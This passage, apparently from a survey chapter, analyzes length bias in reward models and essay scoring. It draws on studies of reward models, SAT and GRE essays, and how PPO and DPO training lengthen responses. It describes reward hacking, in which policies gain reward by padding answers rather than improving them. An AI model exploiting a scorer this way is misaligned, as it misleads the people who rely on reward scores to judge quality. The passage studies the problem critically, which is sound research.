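The same calculation also gives about 0.5 for Stack and RLCD, so much of the apparent amplification is to be expected from a model that has learned little besides length. Stack's correlation of 0.55 is close to the prediction. The correlations for WebGPT (0.72) and RLCD (0.67) are well above it, which suggests that those two models rely on length more than their training labels justify.

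The excess may be partly an artifact of how Singhal and colleagues measured the correlations. They used responses sampled from a single language model, which probably differ less in quality than the labeled pairs do, so length would account for a larger share of the variation in reward.

### What the models learned with confidence

To see how the preference arose, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes through the data and recorded the reward gap for each training pair after every pass except the first. They called the average gap the model's confidence. A large positive value means the model gave the response the labeler chose a much higher reward than the one the labeler rejected, and a large negative value means the reverse.

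Most pairs had a confidence near zero, meaning the models never learned to tell the two responses apart, even after seeing the correct label several times. The researchers grouped the pairs by confidence and applied the length-only baseline to each group. The baseline's accuracy rose steadily with confidence. Labelers had usually preferred the longer response in pairs the model got confidently right, and the shorter one in pairs it got confidently wrong. The pattern was clearest in WebGPT.

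The training formula gives a factor of 0.88 to a pair that the model ranks wrongly by two points, and 0.12 to a pair it ranks correctly by two points. Confident errors therefore do the most to lower the weight on length. These errors remained after five passes, which suggests the model had found no other feature that would correct them without making its other predictions worse.

Singhal and colleagues infer that reward models may rely too heavily on a small set of "easy" pairs in which the longer response wins. The evidence fits this but doesn't establish the direction of causation. A model that relied on length for any other reason would also be most confident where the lengths differed most, and wrong there whenever the labeler preferred the shorter response. Most of the correlation on RLCD also remained after the researchers balanced the data by length, so a surplus of pairs won by the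 longer response can't be the whole explanation.

Reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate than those with 7 billion, although both are small by current standards.

### Helpful and harmless data

The same pattern appeared with a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which labelers chose the more helpful or more harmless of two responses. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary reward model on this dataset and used it to score 4,000 responses from a fine-tuned language model. They plotted reward against the logarithm of length and found a strong positive correlation. Because the plot pools responses to different prompts, some of the long responses may have answered questions that called for length, which makes the plot weaker evidence than the same-prompt correlations.

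Shen and colleagues treat length as a confounder, a nuisance variable tied to both the content of a response and its label. Longer responses may tend to have better content, or annotators may simply prefer longer text. They warn that a reward model can score almost perfectly on held-out pairs and still not reflect what people want. Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so a shortcut that worked in training also works on them. The shortcut can fail once a policy produces different kinds of responses.

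Nothing in the training procedure favors long text. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness judgments alone, and its rewards had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. They point out that a short response, such as a refusal to answer, is often harmless. This model was only 68 percent accurate, and the policy they trained on it eventually produced strange outputs, so the reward model also seems to have learned shallow features.

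### Why more data doesn't remove the reliance

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains why a larger dataset wouldn't remove length bias. It divides a reward model's error into two parts. The first comes from having too few examples or too small a network, and it shrinks as either grows. The second comes from imperfections in the data, such as a surplus of long responses among the preferred ones, and more data of the same kind reproduces it.

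Moya and colleagues reach the same conclusion mathematically. Their equilibrium formula describes a model fitted to unlimited data, so the weight it gives to length is not due to sampling error. Their summary, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, reports that neural networks trained by DPO were about 25 percent accurate on a test that reversed the spurious correlations. This was far below chance because the networks kept following the spurious features. Accuracy stayed at about 25 percent when the researchers enlarged the training set from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

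These results depend on the new pairs having the same imbalance as the old ones. A different collection of pairs could raise or lower the weight on length, and the developers of several recent reward models have tried to assemble such a collection.

### Recent reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models in *One Bias After Another*. The oldest, from 2023, is built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and one of these led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when they wrote the paper. The fifth comes from the Allen Institute for AI. According to Fein and colleagues, the developers of the four newer models curated their training data to eliminate the preference for verbose responses.

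An ideal test would compare a response with a copy that differed only in length. Wang and colleagues define a reward as free of length bias if it would stay the same when only the response's length changed. Such copies are hard to make for most text, but school mathematics allows a fair approximation because a solution can be lengthened without changing its answer.

Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. For each problem, they took one wrong and one correct solution generated by a language model, averaging 184 and 171 words respectively. They then had the model rewrite the correct solution more verbosely, to an average of 477 words. They tested whether each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one, first with the short version and then with the long one. A model without length bias would do equally well both times.

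| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct solution | Accuracy, long correct solution | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |

DeBERTa has the usual bias toward longer responses. It can't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when their lengths are similar, and its 83.7 percent in the second column comes from choosing the longer text. The four newer models prefer shorter text instead. On at least a quarter of the problems, the AllenAI model scores the short correct solution above the wrong one but scores the long version of the same solution below it.

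Some of this reversal may be a reasonable penalty for padding, since the rewriting prompt asked for text at least two to three times as long. But padding shouldn't make a correct solution score below an incorrect one. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes that a capable reward model would detect but DeBERTa would miss.

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to efforts to remove the original bias. The equilibrium formula shows one way this could happen, since it gives length a negative weight when the data are balanced for length but longer responses are still better. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, because it doesn't include the same reward models trained on uncurated data.

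The newer models don't always penalize length. Fein and colleagues also measured the correlation between reward and length on three sets of ordinary responses. For RewardBench 2, they pooled the responses to all prompts. For AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from a small language model, computed the correlation within each prompt, and averaged the results.

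| Reward model | RewardBench 2, pooled | AlpacaEval, same prompt | GSM8K, same prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |

(The RewardBench 2 figures are rank correlations, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.)

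All five models give longer responses higher rewards on RewardBench 2, but the pooled correlations mix length bias with real differences between prompts and between good and bad responses. Correlations among responses to the same prompt are better evidence. On AlpacaEval, the three Skywork models still slightly favor longer responses, though the highest of their correlations, 0.134, corresponds to less than 2 percent of the variance in reward. The AllenAI model slightly favors shorter ones. On GSM8K, the newer models' correlations are all close to zero.

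These figures are lower than the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found, but much of the difference must come from the test rather than from progress in reward models, because DeBERTa, which is plainly biased toward length, scores only 0.168 on AlpacaEval. Comparing models on the same test is fairer, and there the newer ones rely on length less than DeBERTa does.

A correlation near zero also doesn't rule out length bias. Skywork Qwen 8B has a correlation of −0.005 on ordinary GSM8K solutions, but its accuracy falls by almost 14 points when the correct solution becomes nearly three times as long. A correlation only describes how a reward model behaves over the range of lengths in the sample, and the model can behave quite differently outside that range.

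Other recent work finds that reward models still rely too much on surface features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness. On average, these features had a correlation of −0.12 with human preference labels and +0.36 with the labels of a strong reward model. These are averages over all five features, not figures for length alone. But training that amplifies a slight human preference doesn't easily explain the opposite signs, unless the reward model learned from people with different tastes.

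All of these results concern reward models that outsiders can download and test. The large AI companies' private reward models may behave differently.

### No weight to read off

E-rater's designers could set how much length counted toward the score, but a reward model has no length weight to set or inspect. Its reliance on length is an example of what *DynaCF* (2026) calls shortcut learning, in which a model uses surface differences between responses that happen to correlate with the labels.

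The network may also respond to length indirectly, through features that correlate with it, much as e-rater did through its organization and development features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats the number of characters as one of several surface cues, along with line breaks, exclamation marks and bold type. A long response usually has more paragraphs than a short one, so a reward model that favored paragraphs would seem to favor length. Only tests that vary either length or the number of paragraphs while holding the other constant could separate the two effects.

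Fein and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell verbose solutions from concise ones using only the activations in each reward model's final layer, the internal numbers the model uses to compute the reward. For the four newer models, the classifier ranked a random verbose solution above a random concise one between 99.6 and 100 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the activations held no usable information about length.

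This shows that the information is available to the reward, but not how much the reward depends on it. DeBERTa's rewards had the strongest positive relationship with length in all of these tests, yet its figure was the lowest of the five, at 83.7 percent.

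## When length is evidence of quality and when it is a bias

A scorer is biased toward length only if it gives the same content a higher score for using more words, and the longer version does not deserve the higher score. Critics often treat a correlation between length and score as proof of bias, but the correlation alone does not establish either condition.

Suppose that on some test, 400-word essays average a 5 and 200-word essays average a 3. The students who wrote more may have had better arguments, which a rater might have given a 5 even at half the length. Length would then correlate with the score without affecting it. Or the rater might score the longer version of an essay higher because the extra words contain an example that makes the argument clearer. Length would then have a legitimate effect on the score.

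Each claim needs its own evidence. A set of scored texts and their word counts is enough to establish a length correlation. To show that length affects the score, one needs an experiment with two versions of a text that differ only in length. To show bias, one also needs a standard of quality that doesn't come from the scorer. For a prompt $x$ with a short version $y_s$ and a long version $y_l$ of the same response,

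$$\text{length bias} = \big[R(x, y_l) - R(x, y_s)\big] - \big[Q(x, y_l) - Q(x, y_s)\big]$$

where $R$ is the score a text gets and $Q$ is the score it deserves. Nobody can observe $Q$, so researchers substitute the scores of expert raters, an official answer or a majority vote among several people. Each substitute may have a length bias of its own. The result can also be negative, if a scorer gives too little credit for useful detail.

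### Two readings of the essay correlations

*Wordiness* (Powers, 2005) reviewed research on response length and quality, mostly in essay tests. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that most of those studies found correlations between 0.50 and 0.70. Powers wanted correlational studies to show where length could be ruled out as a cause of quality, and experiments to establish any causal link.

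Fleckenstein and colleagues describe two readings of the correlation between essay length and human ratings. Under the "appropriate heuristic" assumption, raters are right to associate length with quality because a writer needs a certain number of words to develop a point. This is especially plausible for people writing in a foreign language, since writing a lot in half an hour is itself an achievement for them. Under the "judgment bias" assumption, length is at least partly irrelevant to writing skill and distorts the rater's judgment.

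Their review includes a primary-school study that somewhat supports the first reading. Length correlated at 0.62 with overall ratings and also with ratings of meaning and communication, but at only 0.09 with ratings of grammar and spelling. If long texts simply made a good impression, we would expect that to affect every rating. However, a longer text also has room for more mistakes, which could cancel the effect on grammar and spelling ratings.

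In the first of their own two studies, Fleckenstein and colleagues analyzed 2,389 English essays that upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland had written in 30 minutes. Trained raters at ETS scored the essays from 0 to 5. The researchers estimated each student's English proficiency from school grades, reading and listening tests, and the student's view of their own writing. Proficiency correlated with word count at only 0.36. Proficiency and background variables such as gender and country together explained 38 percent of the variance in the raters' scores. Adding word count raised this to 62 percent.

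Fleckenstein and colleagues found that raters gave longer essays higher scores even when the students seemed equally proficient, and they see this as possible evidence that raters are biased toward length. But as they acknowledge, none of their proficiency measures directly tested writing. Two students can read English equally well and still differ in how well they develop an argument, and word count may partly reflect that difference.

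Their second study was an experiment with 84 trainee teachers who had never rated texts of this type. The researchers picked 45 of the essays, five for each combination of three lengths and three expert scores, so that length was unrelated to score. Some combinations were rare. Of the 1,308 essays available, 218 long ones had a score of 4, compared with only 22 short ones. Each trainee rated nine essays using the same rubric as the experts.

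| Expert score | Trainees' mean rating, short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

The trainees gave shorter essays higher ratings, mainly among the weak ones. If the expert scores are correct, the trainees undervalue length. But if the experts overvalue it, a long essay with a score of 2 is worse than a short essay with a score of 2, because its length raised its score, and the trainees would be right to rate it lower.

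Fleckenstein and colleagues consider both explanations and prefer the first, since they find it implausible that novices would be less biased than highly trained raters. I don't find this convincing as a general rule, because training teaches raters a shared standard, which could give too much credit for length. Their own review cites two studies in which scores correlated with length slightly more strongly for experienced raters than for novices. The experiment shows that the two groups valued length differently under the same rubric, so they can't both have been applying it correctly. It doesn't measure the effect of length with content held fixed, because different students wrote the short and long essays.

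### The SAT essay

The best-known dispute about length concerned the SAT, an American college entrance test, which added a 25-minute essay in March 2005. Raters scored each essay from 1 to 6. Perelman compared length with score in about fifty samples published by the test's owner, the College Board, including some used to train raters. *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* (Winerip, 2005) reported his results in the New York Times. According to CJR's summary of that article, *Obfuscate Your Way to The Top* (2005), the shortest essays, at about 100 words, got a 1, and the longest, at about 400, got a 6. Perelman said that someone who graded the essays by length alone would "be right over 90 percent of the time".

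Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, researchers at the College Board, replied in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* with a much larger sample of 2,820 essays from the first three test dates. Word count correlated with the score at 0.62 and explained 39 percent of the variance, similar to earlier research, where correlations were typically in the 0.60s. They argued that a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view, and that raters properly take development into account. They also pointed to an essay that scored 11 out of 12 with 220 words, when the average essay had 290.

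These two sets of findings are more compatible than they look. In the College Board's data, essays are on average about 60 words longer for each additional point on the six-point scale, so a five-point difference corresponds to about 300 words. That is also the difference in length between Perelman's shortest and longest samples. He and the College Board disagree mainly about how closely individual essays follow this trend.

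Much of that disagreement could come from how the College Board chose its samples. A published set has to illustrate every score, whereas most real essays score near the middle. If a sample had equal numbers of essays at each score from 1 to 6, its scores would have about twice the spread of real scores. If essays also vary in length by the same amount at every score, the wider spread alone would raise the correlation from 0.62 to about 0.85. Sample essays are also supposed to be clear examples of their scores, which might raise the correlation further.

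The 90 percent figure also depends on what counts as "right". If we take the College Board's prediction error and assume a bell-shaped distribution, a guess based on word count would match the exact total about 29 percent of the time. It would come within two points of the total, or one point per rater, about 93 percent of the time, but guessing the average score for everyone would do so about 86 percent of the time. Perelman's claim may therefore be true of real SAT essays if "right" means within two points, but accuracy by that standard is weak evidence that length predicts scores.

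The multiple-choice writing questions on the same test offer an outside check on whether raters gave too much credit for length. Kobrin and colleagues report that word count correlated at 0.42 with the combined writing score, which in turn correlated at 0.73 with the essay score. Holding the essay score constant leaves only the multiple-choice part of the combined score to vary, and its partial correlation with word count comes to about −0.06. If raters had given far too much credit for length, then among students with the same essay score, those who wrote more should have done noticeably worse on the multiple-choice questions, but they did only slightly worse. The check is imperfect because multiple-choice questions can't measure how well someone develops an idea, and noise in the essay scores could hide some excess credit for length.

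### The same words at a different apparent length

Some students believed that reaching the second page would raise their score by making the essay look long. Kobrin and colleagues found that essays reaching the second page averaged 7.4 out of 12, while the others averaged 5.3. After they adjusted for word count, the averages were 7.2 and 6.5. The remaining gap suggests that raters may respond to how long an essay looks, though it could also reflect other differences between students with large and small handwriting.

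Experiments can separate an essay's appearance from its content by copying it word for word in another format. *A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays From a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Wolfe, Bolton and colleagues, 1993) describes a 1992 experiment in which Powers and others had raters score 64 essays in both handwritten and typed form. The handwritten versions got higher scores, and writing researchers who examined the papers noticed that the typed versions looked shorter. When Powers's group double-spaced the typed essays and trained raters to allow for differences in appearance, the gap narrowed. This fits an effect of apparent length, but the group made both changes together, and poor handwriting had also hidden some mechanical errors.

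Wolfe and colleagues got a different result with 157 essays by tenth-grade students. The originals scored about a quarter of a point higher than the copies on a six-point scale, whether the original was handwritten or typed. If apparent length had been the main influence, handwritten copies of typed essays should have scored higher than the originals. Copying itself seems to have lowered scores, and any effect of apparent length was too small to outweigh that.

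Test takers can lengthen an essay with "shell" language, stock phrases that would fit almost any essay. *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy* (ETS, 2013) tested a program for detecting shell language on more than 200,000 essays from the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), a test for graduate school applicants. Raters then rescored a selection of essays, and the study found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores. This is somewhat reassuring about stock phrases, but it doesn't rule out an effect of topic-specific filler.

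### Time limits and the task

Perelman later argued that length matters largely because the tests are short and timed, on topics students haven't prepared. He used College Board reports and other data, including tests he had given at MIT, to compare how much variance length and score shared under different time limits.

| Time allowed | Variance in scores shared with length |
| --- | --- |
| 25 minutes | 40–60% |
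| 1 hour | about 20% |
| 72 hours | 10% or less |

He also cites a study of untimed essays of up to 1,250 words for a first-year psychology course, in which the figure was only 1.7 percent. His explanation is that when students have little time and no prior knowledge, they differ mainly in how much they manage to write.

The table is good evidence that the correlation between length and score depends on the task and not only on the rater. It is much weaker evidence that raters respond differently to an extra sentence in each setting, because the figures come from different students, topics and raters. The spread of lengths probably differs too, since Perelman notes that most assignments outside such tests specify a length range and that almost all students stay within it.

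A narrower range lowers the correlation even if the raters don't change at all. Start with the SAT figure of 39 percent, and suppose that raters keep giving the same credit per extra word while all other variation in scores stays the same. If the spread of lengths shrinks by a factor $k$, the share of variance becomes

$$\frac{0.39\,k^2}{0.39\,k^2 + 0.61}$$

Halving the spread reduces the share to about 14 percent, and cutting the spread to a third reduces the share to about 7 percent. A rater with a constant length bias could therefore produce a gradient much like Perelman's.

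A better test would randomly assign time limits and use the same raters throughout. Powers and Fowles (1997), in *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test*, did this over a narrower range of time limits. About 300 prospective graduate students each wrote one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60. The extra time raised scores by 0.9 points on a scale from 2 to 12, but did not detectably change how well the scores correlated with outside signs of writing ability, such as grades in courses that required writing (0.30 with 40 minutes, 0.32 with 60).

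Powers and Fowles don't report length correlations, so we can't check Perelman's gradient directly. But if short time limits made length a serious distortion, we might expect scores to reflect ability better when writers had more time. Their results showed no sign of this, although a 20-minute difference may be too small to reveal it.

Students who called themselves fast writers scored about 1.5 points higher than those who called themselves slow. Powers and Fowles suspect that the two groups differed in writing proficiency as well as speed, which supports the view that length is evidence of skill in a timed test. But they also say the GRE writing test isn't meant to reflect how fast people work. Credit for length that came purely from speed would therefore be a bias on that test, but not on a test of fluency.

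### Longer answers score higher, longer writers don't

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows how the same grades can seem to reveal a preference for longer answers or no preference. The study used two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. These six configurations answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, and each then graded every answer using the question's scoring guidance, which usually included an official answer.

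Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher. The median rank correlation between length and score was 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the judge. Yet Sonnet's answers were about 2.3 times as long as Luna's (roughly 520 characters compared with 230) and scored about the same, averaging 0.875 of full marks to Luna's 0.868. Luna's average also rose from 0.790 to 0.934 with more reasoning effort, while its answers hardly changed in length.

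Lin calls this an aggregation reversal, or Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. Among answers to the same question, those that cover more of the rubric tend to be both longer and better, but across writers, length mostly reflects how many words each writer uses to make a point.

In an invented example, two writers each submit three answers to a question worth four points. The terse writer needs 60 characters to earn a point, and the wordy writer needs 135.

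| | Answer earning 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terse writer | 120 characters | 180 | 240 |
| Wordy writer | 270 characters | 405 | 540 |

The judge here gives no credit for length, but length and score still have a rank correlation of 0.48 across the six answers, because within each style the fuller answers are longer. But both writers average three points, although one writes 2.25 times as much as the other.

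Lin's correlations are higher than 0.48. Lin's judges graded a blank answer sheet for each question to check that it scored zero. Lin leaves these sheets out of the statistics on judge agreement. If the length correlations included them, that would help explain the high values, since a blank answer is both the shortest and the worst. Adding a blank answer to the invented example raises its correlation to 0.68.

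Lin concludes that the judges reward answers for the criteria they cover, not for their length. The comparison makes this plausible, but it involves only two families of writers. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse than Luna's and the judges gave a small bonus for length, the averages could also be equal. Ruling this out would require human markers, whom Lin didn't use, or versions of the same answer at different lengths. The study also provides little evidence about essays, because the six configurations' essays all scored within 0.04 of one another.

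### Chat responses

How much length should affect the score varies even more for chat responses than for essays. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol wants a number, while someone who asks how to prepare for a job interview may want a page of advice. Even among responses to the same prompt, a correlation between length and score can't show whether the model rewards length itself or what the longer responses contain.

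In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the average change in reward when only the length of a response changes. They had GPT-4o rewrite responses to a different length and instructed it to leave everything else alone. Subtracting the average reward of short responses from that of long ones would be simpler, but the result would include the effects of every other difference between the two groups.

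GPT-4o didn't fully comply. For instance, it corrected typing errors whatever attribute it was supposed to change. Comparing an original with its rewrite would therefore measure the effect of the corrections as well. Reber and colleagues instead had GPT-4o rewrite each rewrite back toward the original length, then compared the two rewrites. Both had been through GPT-4o, so the incidental changes should cancel on average. This works if the changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward simply adds to that of length.

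Reber and colleagues checked the double-rewrite method on a program that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative, whose output should not depend on length. As they selected reviews so that more of the long ones were positive, the simple comparison showed a growing effect of length, while the double rewrite still showed almost none. They then tested several leading reward models of the time, and the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite did. They suggest that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artifact of such simple comparisons.

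That challenges conclusions drawn from correlations, but an average effect near zero wouldn't prove that a reward model handles length well. Reber and colleagues note that adding an attribute to responses that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from responses that have it. There is good reason to expect this with length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to the relationship between length and reward. They found that reward rose steeply with length among short responses, then flattened among longer ones and sometimes fell slightly. Lengthening a short response might therefore raise its reward, while lengthening a long one might leave it unchanged. But the curve comes from ordinary responses, so it may also show that detail stops being useful beyond a certain point.

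To find out whether a preference for longer responses is justified, one has to ask people to judge the same pairs of responses that the models judged. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did this for 100 one-sentence questions that users had asked chatbots. The researchers used the double-rewrite method to produce a shorter and a more verbose response to each question, and took the majority vote of three people on each pair. Four reward models and three automated judges chose the verbose version 60.1 percent of the time on the same pairs.

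The figure would be about 50 percent if neither length nor anything that changed with it had an effect. The difference is modest, and with only 100 questions the margin of error for a single model is about 10 points either way. The rewriting also changed the content somewhat. In the paper's example, a 10-word sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a 41-word one. Most of the added text is padding, but it also suggests jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, which some users would find helpful.

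The researchers also counted how often a model's choice differed from the human majority. Averaged over the five features they studied, this happened in 39.4 percent of comparisons, and for the automated judges length was one of the two features with the largest deviations. Even a model that chose the verbose version exactly as often as people did could disagree with them about which questions called for it. If people and a model each chose the verbose version 60 percent of the time but independently of one another, they would disagree on

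$$2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$$

or 48 percent of the pairs. On average such a model would favor length no more than people do, yet it would often choose a long response where they wanted a short one, and the reverse.

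## How responses grow longer under preference optimization

Training a policy on scores from a reward model that slightly favors longer responses makes the policy's responses longer gradually, over many small updates.

### From a higher reward to a longer response

Researchers often do this training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the policy. The policy samples each token, so its responses vary in length. PPO compares each response's reward with a predicted reward, then makes the tokens in responses that scored above the prediction more likely and the tokens in those that scored below it less likely.

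Suppose a policy is equally likely to answer a prompt in 80, 100 or 120 tokens, and the three responses get rewards of −0.2, 0 and 0.2. An idealized update multiplies each probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales. The longest response's share rises from 33 to 40 percent, the shortest one's falls to 27 percent, and the mean length goes from 100 tokens to just under 103. For small updates of this kind,

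$$\text{change in mean length} \approx \eta \times \mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{reward})$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step (1 in the example). The covariance is the correlation multiplied by the spread of the lengths and the spread of the rewards. It makes no difference to the formula why length and reward go together. If longer responses score higher because they explain more, the policy gets longer just the same.

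Reweighting three fixed responses could never raise the mean above 120 tokens. A language model can go further because an update changes its general behavior. Every response ends when the policy produces a stop token, so its length depends on the probability of stopping at each step. A policy that stops after each sentence with probability 1/4 writes four sentences on average. If training lowers that probability to 1/8, the average rises to eight, and the reward model then scores some responses that are longer than nearly anything the policy wrote before.

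The KL penalty may do little to stop this. If the sentences themselves stay equally likely, the divergence from halving the stopping probability is

$$\log\tfrac{1}{2} + 7\log\tfrac{7}{6} \approx 0.39$$

With $\beta$ at 0.04, doubling the length this way subtracts about 0.015 points from the reward. The actual reduction is larger, since a model with no relevant material left has to write less likely sentences, but a small increase in the reward model's score for the four extra sentences is enough to outweigh it.

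### The growth that Singhal and colleagues measured

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues ran PPO against the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD reward models. The policies started as 7-billion-parameter Llama models that other groups had fine-tuned on example responses. Training usually took 150 to 200 updates of 64 responses each.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
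| Mean length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Increase | 130% | 27% | 59% |

The Stack figure understates the pressure toward length, because responses were capped at 256 tokens and the trained policy almost always hit that cap. The WebGPT mean of 230 tokens exceeds the training limit of 156, which was raised to 256 for testing. This suggests that the policy had learned hardly ever to stop before the limit, so it kept writing when the limit was raised.

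Whether PPO lengthens responses depends on the reward. When researchers trained a policy on their harmlessness reward model, whose scores fell slightly as responses got longer, the policy's responses did not get longer.

Some of the added text was useful. One WebGPT question is which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model answered in a few words that it was paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose the iron and aluminum nails, then discussed the rejected options for several more sentences. Length exploitation means getting a higher score from extra text that doesn't improve the response to the same degree, and a token count doesn't distinguish the correction from the rest of the added text.

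### How much of the reward gain came from length

To find out what PPO had improved besides length, Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length from before and after training. They sorted the responses into bins 20 tokens wide. Within each bin they subtracted the starting model's average reward from the trained policy's, then averaged these differences, weighting each bin by the number of responses in it. They called the result the non-length reward gain:

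$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\text{ after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{ before}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ counts the responses in bin $b$ from both models together, and $N$ is the total.

In a hypothetical example, responses are sorted into a short bin and a long bin. The starting model writes 80 short responses with an average reward of 0 and 20 long ones with an average of 1, for an overall average of 0.2. The trained policy writes 20 short responses averaging 0.1 and 80 long ones averaging 1.1, for an overall average of 0.9. The overall average rises by 0.7, but the average within each bin rises by only 0.1. That 0.1 is the non-length gain, about 14 percent of the total, and the other 86 percent comes from writing long responses more often.

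| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share remaining within bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer responses. On Stack, a larger share came from other changes. This may again reflect the token limit, since the starting model's responses were already close to it and the policy had little room to lengthen them. The researchers also suggest that reward on technical questions may depend more on features other than length.

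The 2 percent figure is not very reliable, because the calculation needs bins that contain responses from both models, and on WebGPT and Stack the lengths before and after training barely overlapped. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the KL penalty tripled, which kept the WebGPT policy's responses at 120 tokens on average. The share of the gain within bins was then 15 percent on WebGPT, 57 percent on Stack and 19 percent on RLCD. The total gain on WebGPT was much smaller in that run (0.20), but most of it still came from length.

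Even with perfect overlap, the method would attribute to length the effects of everything that accompanies it, such as fuller coverage of the question. The non-length gain therefore can't show whether the longer responses deserved the extra reward.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a formula that considers nothing but length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

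The reward is highest when a response is exactly $L$ tokens long, with $L$ set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The paper compares the resulting policies with the starting models, using its simulated annotators as the judge. It also tests sampling eight responses from the starting model and keeping the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model and its mean response length in tokens.

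| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three tasks. With 500 prompts per task, chance alone can move a win rate by about four points either way, so the gaps between the first two rows could all be noise.

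The judge is also biased toward longer responses, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, and this bias may have raised the win rates of every method that lengthened responses. But it can't fully explain the length-only policy's win rates. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight responses was longer than what the length-only policy wrote, yet the judge did not favor it over an ordinary response from the starting model. The length-only policy must have learned something besides length, even though it was rewarded only for length.

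The researchers think the KL penalty is responsible. A policy can reach a target length by repeating itself, but repetitive text is unlikely under the starting model, so it incurs a larger penalty than added detail does. The third row fits this explanation, since without the penalty the policies on WebGPT and RLCD wrote longer responses and won less often.

The experiment shows that a 58 percent win rate over the starting model, as scored by this judge, is no evidence that a policy learned much from human preferences. It does not show that the learned reward models learned nothing useful beyond length, although the results are often read that way. Two policies can beat a common opponent equally often and still differ when compared directly, and on WebGPT one of them wrote nearly twice as much as the other.

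### Why DPO also lengthens responses

DPO also lengthens responses, although it trains on a fixed set of pairs and never rewards the policy for longer responses it generates. When Singhal and colleagues trained DPO policies on their three datasets, mean length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, made the first detailed study of this growth. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and on human judgments of short summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogues, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summaries. Although these differences were small, the DPO policies wrote responses about twice as long on average as those in the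 data, and longer still with a smaller $\beta$.

In one example, a user who needs to move couches and beds asks whether anyone can drive a rental truck. Before DPO, the model answered "No." Afterwards, it wrote a paragraph that suggested buying a driver's manual on Amazon and said that renting is better for the environment.

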